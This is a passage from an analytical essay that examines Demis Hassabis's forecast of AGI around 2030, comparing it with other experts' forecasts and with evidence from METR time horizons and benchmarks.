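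Some technologies do seem to stay 20 years away however long people wait. But Hassabis's estimate of the time remaining fell from 20 years to about four over 16 years, as it should if a forecaster keeps to a date, so his forecast can be proved wrong within a few years.

### The revision of October 2026

Hassabis then brought his forecast forward, saying in the Wall Street Journal profile published in October that AGI was two to three years away. The profile gave his estimate from earlier in the year as three to five years, which matches what he said at Stanford, since three to five years from May 2026 is May 2029 to May 2031.

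In May, the midpoint of his estimate was four years away, in May 2030. By October, it was two and a half years away, in April 2029. Five months of that 18-month reduction came from the passing of time, and the other 13 came from a revision to his forecast.

The size of that revision is less certain than its direction. People round such estimates to whole years, and rounding alone could move each midpoint by about six months. Kanchwala also considers the exact path of Hassabis's forecasts disputed, because other outlets attributed longer estimates to him in January and February. But Hassabis did tell the Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

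The later end of Hassabis's range moved the most. The earliest date came forward by seven months, from May 2029 to October 2028, while the latest came forward by 19, from May 2031 to October 2029. The range shrank from two years to one and no longer includes 2030 or 2031. The two ranges still overlap, so AGI in the summer of 2029 would fit both forecasts.

The narrower range shows that his phrases can mislead if taken too literally. If he meant one standard deviation each time, the October forecast is centred on April 2029 with a standard deviation of only six months. The chance of AGI by mid-2030 would then have risen from about 50% to 99% in five months. Five months of progress in AI could hardly justify that increase, and Hassabis surely did not intend it. "Two to three years" is better understood as a rough statement of when he thinks AGI is most likely.

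Hassabis had explained in May why 2029 was becoming possible. He told Axios that he was more confident the industry had found the right technical path, and that he could imagine how useful agents would be after another year of work. He also described "soft self-improvement," in which coding agents make the engineers who build AI much more productive, although the systems were not yet improving on their own. He told Semafor that coding was "starting to work properly" and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics.

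Kanchwala and InternetUA both report Hassabis's new estimate in October and his remark about updating, but neither gives a specific reason for the change. The most likely explanation is that the developments he had described in May continued, since agents kept improving through the summer and autumn. That would be a sensible reason to bring the date forward if agents also speed up work on the abilities AI still lacks. But without knowing which results changed his mind, outsiders cannot check whether a shift of about a year was the right response.

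### The charge of self-interest

Another explanation, from critics, is that short timelines are good for business. Wilkins placed Hassabis among the chief executives who are AI's biggest cheerleaders, and described their usual pitch as a confident prediction with an arbitrary timetable. In the Wired interview Wilkins was criticising, Hassabis said that AGI should bring an era in which people colonise the galaxy, and that this would "begin to happen in 2030".

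The most obvious benefit is money. Frontier labs spend heavily on chips and data centres long before they earn the money back, and investors tolerate this more easily if they think AGI is close. This matters less for Google DeepMind than for OpenAI or Anthropic, because Google can fund the spending from the profits of its other businesses. But Hassabis's other company, Isomorphic Labs, does need outside investors, and it raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, the month of the Stanford talk. Isomorphic is selling medicines, not AGI, but Hassabis told Semafor that, unlike almost every other biotechnology company, it had a machine learning team of "frontier AGI-lab-quality".

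Short timelines can also help a lab keep its staff. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind was struggling to keep top researchers and facing an employee revolt over its defence work. Amid these problems, Hassabis wrote to his staff that AGI was close at hand and that the company had "all the ingredients to lead from here". Researchers who believed AGI was close had a reason to stay until it was built, but they also had a reason to leave if they thought another lab would build it first.

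A desire for influence could also lead Hassabis to favour earlier dates. Governments are more likely to listen to a proposal for regulating AGI if they expect AGI within one or two terms of office. In May, when the US government was considering an order to require testing of new models before release, Hassabis told Axios that safety work needed to speed up and that it was a good moment to "strike while the iron is hot". His new job adds to this motive. Pichai described it as a role in which Hassabis could give his full attention to "actively shaping the future of AGI", and such a role would matter much less if AGI were 30 years away. His reasons for wanting influence may be entirely public-spirited, but they could still tempt him to emphasise the early end of a range.

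His defenders can point out that he was for years one of the more cautious lab leaders. In January 2025, according to Kanchwala, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two or three years. Hassabis was saying five to ten years. Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* quotes Elon Musk's December 2025 prediction that AGI would arrive in 2026. If Hassabis had wanted only to generate excitement, he could have picked an earlier date.

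This is a reasonable defence against the charge of crude hype, but it doesn't remove the incentive. A date of 2030 is close enough to attract money and attention, and a lab behind its rivals benefits from the belief that it still has time to catch up. The difference between the two forecasts has also shrunk, as Hassabis's October range begins in late 2028, within a year of the latest date Amodei's forecast implied.

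His complaint at Stanford that some of his peers were "way too certain" is weaker evidence in his favour. A lab leader risks nothing by criticising competitors for overconfidence, and it makes him look more trustworthy than them. The complaint would count for more if he had stated his own uncertainty precisely. In the July essay he conceded that "nobody in the world knows for sure" what will happen next, but he was writing about the whole future of AI, and he still described AGI as probably only a few short years away.

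The best evidence that Hassabis is sincere is that he seems to have believed in something like the 2030 date long before it was useful to him. By his own account, almost nobody was working on AI in 2010 and most people thought it was a dead end. He was looking for investors then too, but a 20-year forecast was a poor sales pitch because venture capital funds usually want their money back in about ten years.

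Hassabis could be sincere and still be wrong, and the incentive still affects how much an outsider should learn from his word alone. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the evidence inside his lab does or does not point to AGI around 2030, and that a lab leader would announce such a date 90% of the time if the evidence supported it and 60% of the time if it didn't. Hearing the announcement should then raise her estimate from 50% to only 60%. If he would make the announcement just 10% of the time without good evidence, it should raise her estimate to 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why she needs to know what he would have said if the evidence had been worse. Hassabis could make his testimony more valuable by publishing the probability distribution he mentioned in April, together with a test for AGI, because exaggerating would then worsen his score.

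## How other forecasters date AGI

Hassabis expects AGI sooner than most researchers do, but later than some of his rivals have predicted. Comparing the dates requires care because forecasters define AGI differently and several changed their minds during 2026.

### The other lab leaders

Anthropic has published the most specific forecast of any frontier lab. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. That is close to the demanding reading of Hassabis's definition, so Anthropic's date for something similar was about three and a half years earlier than his. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, was sceptical. By December 2026 only a few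 months of the forecast period remained. AI systems had outdone the world's mathematicians on several famous problems but had achieved much less in most other disciplines.

In December 2025, Elon Musk predicted that AGI would arrive in 2026, a year that had less than a month left. He had already missed once, with his claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists that claim among its failed forecasts.

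Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. "Eve" suggests a shorter wait than Hassabis's "foothills", but Altman gave no date, and neither metaphor is precise enough to test. Altman also said that society would need limits on how fast and how far AI systems improve themselves. If governments imposed such limits, AGI could arrive years after it became technically possible, so forecasters should state whether they assume them, which Hassabis does not do.

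### Researchers who expect a longer wait

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, thinks AGI is decades away, as Fast Company Middle East reported in May 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects it to take about a decade, according to a table of forecasts published that June in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for years, is doubtful because of AI's history. He told Time that AI "almost always takes longer" than people predict, and JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting* repeated the remark in January 2026. He also objects to the term AGI, arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised, so the brain is a poor standard for generality. If he is right, Hassabis has put a date on something badly defined, although one could still ask when machines will match people at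 everything people do.

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI went on to make. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, called the prediction "pure fantasy" (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Marcus's mistake weakens his authority on what language models can't do, but it is less informative about when AGI will arrive, because a system can prove great theorems and still be unreliable at ordinary work.

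Many less famous researchers share some of these doubts. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result doesn't imply a particular date, since a researcher who thinks AGI needs a new idea may expect that idea to come next year.

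### The survey of 2,778 researchers

The best-known survey on the timing of AGI is now mainly of historical interest. Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran it in October 2023, after smaller versions in 2016 and 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part.

For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities. A researcher might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, using judgement in both steps. Suppose three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2047 at 90%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 40% but the median is 20%, so the headline date depends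 partly on which one the analyst reports.

The survey described AGI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Other respondents estimated when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

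These answers are very hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, attributes the later date to the time businesses need to adopt the technology. But the survey told both groups to consider what would be feasible and to ignore adoption. More likely, the word "occupation" made people picture particular jobs. Those respondents had just thought about specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and obstacles are easier to notice in a real job than in the phrase "every task". The change of wording moved the answer by 69 years, so 2047 is not a precise expert judgement.

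In 2022, researchers forecast 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations. In a little over a year, they brought those dates forward by 13 and 48 years. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

### The newest expert panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more current survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains that the institute designed LEAP to ask testable questions, such as when self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips, instead of vague ones about AGI.

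In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists about AGI, using an unusually exact definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

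The median expert put the chance that the panel will agree this century at 80%. Assuming it does, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance of no agreement this century. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 0.8 gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the date with an even chance around 2057.

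LEAP's experts answered between 20 April and 11 May, within weeks of the Stanford talk, and they disagreed sharply with Hassabis. On the simplest reading of his forecast, he gave AGI an 84% chance by mid-2031, while they gave it about 20% by 2039. The definitions explain little of this gap, because a system with all the brain's cognitive abilities, at the level of the greatest human minds, would easily meet LEAP's standard of performance. It might cost too much to run at first, and panelists might be slow to recognise it, but neither problem would plausibly take 20 years to solve.

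The forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, is closer to Hassabis's. In February 2026, its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Their question requires one system to meet four conditions, which Longterm Wiki lists. The system must score highly on a test of academic knowledge and another of programming, control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car, and pass a difficult Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person.

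The median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2057 in 2022 and October 2031 a year later, The Decoder reported. By February 2025 it was mid-2030, but it then slipped by about three years, to 2033, even as AI improved quickly. The requirement that a robot build a model car may be part of the reason, since a forecaster impressed by language models could still think that robots will take until 2033 to do it. Hassabis's definition covers only cognitive abilities, so AGI as he defines it could arrive around 2030 even if the Metaculus forecast is correct.

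### How one timeline model works

Some forecasters calculate a date from trends instead of estimating it directly. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published one of the most detailed models of this kind. The group became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Its authors considered this the most likely course of events, but Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

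The model first predicts a milestone called Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simplified version that needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's estimates were:

1. AI currently makes software engineers at the leading companies twice as productive, an "uplift" of 2.
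2. The gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles every five months.
3. Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months at five months per doubling. Counting from August 2026, Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The group also gives other plausible values for each number. Changing one at a time gives these results:

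| Estimates | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.6 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

The present uplift matters most, and nobody knows it well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the minimum, based on a study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their uplift at 4 on average, but people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

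The full model also accounts for how progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, and for how quickly companies can add computing power. It then estimates the time from Automated Coder to an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This later milestone is the one close to what Hassabis means by AGI.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues also ran the model with two other measures of progress, the leading AI company's revenue and the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which made the group more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks. They acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and one of them had seen results from the simple model before choosing his uplift estimates.

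The group has revised its forecasts repeatedly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for the later, expert-level milestone about a year and a half earlier. They made these changes partly because AI was completing longer software tasks sooner than they had expected. But Kokotajlo also relied on his own judgement, rather than a trend, when he revised what Automated Coder would require. He had assumed it would take an AI that could handle tasks lasting three years, and he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

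The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. In October, Voss still reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his AGI forecast back to 2034, but that revision was from January, and he had long since replaced it.

Since August the group has stated that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. One of its forecasters also lowered the model's 70% probability of reaching Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, to allow for whatever the model leaves out.

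### How accurate past forecasts were

Early AI researchers were far too optimistic about general intelligence. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. That same year, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent" machine would probably exist by 2000. The archive lists only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often forecasters were right.

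*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts gave much the same range of dates as amateurs. Predictions that had already failed also closely resembled those whose dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise in AI gave forecasters little advantage on this question. Shane Legg's 2010 estimate of 20 years, which Hassabis still cites, falls within the 15-to-25-year range. A forecaster with no special knowledge would probably have given a similar estimate, though that doesn't make Legg's wrong.

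Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, scored forecasts against the following 18 months and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd's own forecasts were often too slow as well. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September 2026.

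Forecasters were furthest off on original mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median date for AI to solve a top open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. LEAP's experts were more optimistic in 2025 but disagreed widely. A quarter gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

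LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts began to look slow before the survey closed. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and the median LEAP expert expected the best AI of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. On 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours. The same experts gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks by 2030. In October Todd thought AI was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year, which would make eight hours possible in 2027.

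Only the lab leaders were generally too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to Hassabis's four years, AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2038. But a ratio drawn from short forecasts may not hold for longer ones. It also comes from predictions about AI capabilities, while forecasters who expected little effect on economic growth and employment by 2026 were right.

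These results seem to favour people with short timelines, but Epoch AI's earlier *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted that year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland has short timelines, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades. Erdil's main reason is that he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI, so rapid progress on FrontierMath does not show that he is wrong.

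### Comparing the dates

| Forecaster | Forecast made | What the date refers to | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | December 2025 | AGI | 2026 | Business Chief |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Redwood Research |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (median) | AI Futures Project |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | All the brain's cognitive abilities | 2030, plus or minus a year | McDowell |
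| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 (median) | AI Futures Project |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Four tests, one with a robot | 2033 (median) | 80,000 Hours |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Outperforming top professionals in non-physical work | 2047 (median, if before 2100) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | The same | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | Forecasting Research Institute |
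| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 (median) | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 (median) | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* |
| Ng | May 2026 | AGI | Decades away | Fast Company Middle East |

Several forecasts fall close to 2030, but they aren't all independent. Kokotajlo used the survey of Anthropic's employees to estimate how fast AI was improving, and deferred partly to Lifland and another researcher on the doubling time. His group also gives some weight to what researchers at the labs expect. If those researchers are too optimistic, his forecast will share some of their error.

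Forecasts can also differ between groups because people's views on AGI influence where they work. Someone who thinks AGI is near has more reason to join a frontier lab than someone who thinks it is far off. Lab leaders would therefore tend to have short timelines even if nobody had inside knowledge or a motive to exaggerate. Academics may tend to have longer timelines for similar reasons.

The dates in the table refer to different achievements, so averaging them would make little sense. But the gap between Hassabis and the LEAP experts comes mostly from a disagreement about how soon AI will be able to do the most demanding intellectual work. The experts' record on recent progress is a reason to move their dates earlier, but it doesn't establish 2030. They could have badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming and still be right that other abilities will take much longer.

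## The reasons for expecting AGI within a few years

Hassabis has not published a full argument for his date. In McDowell's transcript of the Stanford talk he gives two reasons: agents that use tools had become useful in people's work that year, and the leading labs could see what was still missing. His other interviews of 2026 supply more. Put together, the case seems to need four premises:

1. Present methods plus a few additions are enough to build AGI.
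2. Researchers are closing the remaining gaps quickly.
3. Computing power, money and electricity will keep growing until about 2030.
4. AI is speeding up research on AI.

Hassabis has said outright that present methods are nearly enough for AGI, and his remark about agents implies that the gaps are closing. The premise about resources is a reconstruction, since he has said little about them beyond calling computing power a bottleneck. The premise about AI research is also partly a reconstruction, because he has described coding agents making engineers more productive but hasn't said how much his forecast date depends on this.

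If the four premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four hold would be only 41%. That is probably too pessimistic, because the premises support each other. For example, if AI speeds up research enough, AGI could still arrive around 2030 even if the supply of chips grows more slowly than expected.

### Present methods plus a few additions are enough

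In January 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He thought that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but that something new would probably be needed. By the spring he thought the two possibilities equally likely, according to The AI Corner, a newsletter. In both interviews he was confident that today's large general-purpose models would be part of the final system.

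His list of what is missing varies a little. Kostov's *Google DeepMind CEO, Demis Hassabis, on AGI by 2030* reports one version: continual learning, memory, consistency and an understanding of the physical world.

Language models lack continual learning, so they don't retain corrections from one session to the next. A model told that a company writes dates the European way will follow the rule while the instruction is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The user has to repeat the instruction in the next session, whereas a new employee would usually remember it after hearing it once. Hassabis described Google's personalisation feature as "baby steps" towards fixing this.

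Simply training the model further each night tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which adjusting the parameters for a new task damages what the model learned before. Hassabis co-wrote a paper on this problem, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2017). He told Kantrowitz that nobody had solved continual learning yet. His main reason for optimism was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, though he admitted that games are much easier than the real world.

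Memory is a closely related gap, but it concerns particular facts and events more than skills. An agent on the third day of a project may have forgotten why it rejected an approach on the first. A longer context window helps, but a standard transformer compares every word in the window with every other, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation needed for those comparisons. Hassabis would prefer a system that keeps only what matters, as he thinks the brain does.

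Inconsistency hurts agents most on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a sudden leap in ability, which may partly explain why agents became useful so quickly in 2026.

The last gap is physical understanding. Hassabis wants AI to have a "world model", an internal model of how objects behave and what causes what, that it could use to predict the results of an action before taking it. A robot needs this to plan its movements. He thinks people also depend on such a model for long-term plans, such as spending four years on a degree to get a better job ten years later. He regards DeepMind's video generator, Veo, as a step toward a world model because it has learned roughly how liquids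 and solid objects move. But its videos only have to look right to people, and he acknowledged that their physics is not accurate.

In the same interview he set a higher standard for AGI than in his July definition by also requiring control of the body. If he still holds that view, slow progress in robotics could delay AGI even after all the purely mental gaps have closed.

The date of AGI depends heavily on whether one breakthrough is missing or two. Suppose that large enough breakthroughs arrive at random, on average once every three years. The chance of at least one in the four years after the Stanford talk would be 74%, but the chance of at least two would be only 38%. The three-year figure is invented, and breakthroughs may come faster now that the labs employ many more researchers than when they developed today's methods. Even so, "one or two" covers a wide range of dates, and researchers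 would still have to make each new idea work in a large model.

Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong base for AGI. He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the world. A baby, for example, learns that unsupported objects fall long before she can read about gravity. LeCun would build AI around systems that learn to predict what happens next from video and other sensory data, instead of adding such abilities to a language model.

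Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he does not think large models are a dead end, and that the only real question is whether they are one component of AGI or all of it. At Stanford he suggested that language took AI further than he expected because it contains more information about the world than linguists had assumed. He suggested that some more information comes from the people who rate a model's answers during training, since they live in the physical world and their ratings pass on a little of what they know about it.

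Hassabis and LeCun disagree less than the phrase "dead end" suggests, since both think AGI needs a world model. Hassabis expects to merge it with a language model, and he can point to AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which successfully combined neural networks with other techniques. Progress in 2026 also supports his view, because models built on language kept improving at tasks that have little to do with ordinary text. But refuting LeCun would require a system that reliably understands the physical world, and nobody has built one.

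### The gaps are closing fast

In January Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away. By May he said three to five, although his list of missing abilities had hardly changed. He therefore seems to have shortened his forecast because he became more confident about how fast researchers will develop those abilities.

The most popular evidence for fast progress is METR's graph of time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may take only ten minutes to do a two-hour task.

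METR (2026) explained the calculation in March, when its test set contained about 230 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and more than 20 hours. Each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

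The same curve gives horizons for stricter standards. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a β of roughly 0.6. That makes its 80% horizon a little over an hour, and extending the curve to 99% gives about 20 seconds. METR warns that its curve fits very short tasks badly, so the 99% figure shouldn't be taken literally. Still, a model can manage a long day's work half the time and be far from the consistency Hassabis wants.

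AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, have grown quickly. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that they had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January, when the record was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. By then the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

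A working week is about 40 hours and a working year about 2,000, so a one-year horizon is 5.6 doublings beyond a one-week horizon. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that reached a week, was released in September 2026. From that date, reaching a one-year horizon would take until May 2028 at the recent pace, or until December 2029 at the older pace of about seven months per doubling. A system that succeeds at half of all year-long software projects would not necessarily be AGI, but both dates fit Hassabis's forecast, and this is probably the best numerical argument for it.

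Measurement errors have a limited effect on the argument. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction because people work at such different speeds. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the dates by only four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though this estimate could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest programmers.

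Estimates of individual models' horizons are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR tested the estimate by counting all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This should have made the model look better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because a steeper curve then fitted the results. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced the estimate to about seven hours.

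Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether equal proportional increases in task length are equally hard for AI. In results from 228 tasks and 26 models, half-hour tasks were barely harder than two-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early progress was easier than it appeared. Above half an hour, difficulty again seemed to rise regularly with task length, which is mildly reassuring for anyone extrapolating from today's longer horizons.

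#### Two other measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, as Epoch AI reported that month in *The Epoch Brief*. That was five points above the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two and a half points every two months. One large gain is weak evidence that the trend has sped up, but it is hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

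ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing one of the gaps. It puts a model in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). These are remarkable gains in eight months, but the test measures learning within a session. A model can get full marks without retaining anything afterwards, so continual learning remains unsolved.

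#### What the scores leave out

A benchmark score cannot show how much more intelligent one model is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that this would require a scale on which every unit represents the same improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, and no such scale exists for AI. The Epoch index has risen in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizons have risen exponentially. Both cover mostly the same models over the same years, so the shape of a graph does not show whether intelligence itself is growing steadily or explosively.

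Benchmarks also favour work that a computer can check. So does reinforcement learning, which needs a clear signal of success, and this helps explain why AI has improved most at mathematics and programming. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This fits Hassabis's view that taste is among the hardest things for a machine to acquire.

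In November OpenAI published figures on how its own researchers use agents, which show a further gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). A horizon of around three hours on real work is 3.7 doublings short of METR's week, or just over a year at METR's pace. If both horizons grew equally fast, AGI by 2030 would remain plausible.

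*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI's time horizons on benchmarks and in real-world use do not grow equally fast. Naam compared the benchmark trend for the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, with data from OpenAI and Google. The trend predicted a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, but the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted.

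The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is an estimate from Epoch index scores, not a METR measurement. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as stated, because the instructions are wrong or the idea does not work, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of a lab's tasks are impossible, an agent needs to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks explain the slow growth less well, unless their share also rose. Four months is a short period, though, and the next year of data from inside the labs will be more informative about Hassabis's date than another benchmark record.

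### Computing power, money and electricity keep growing

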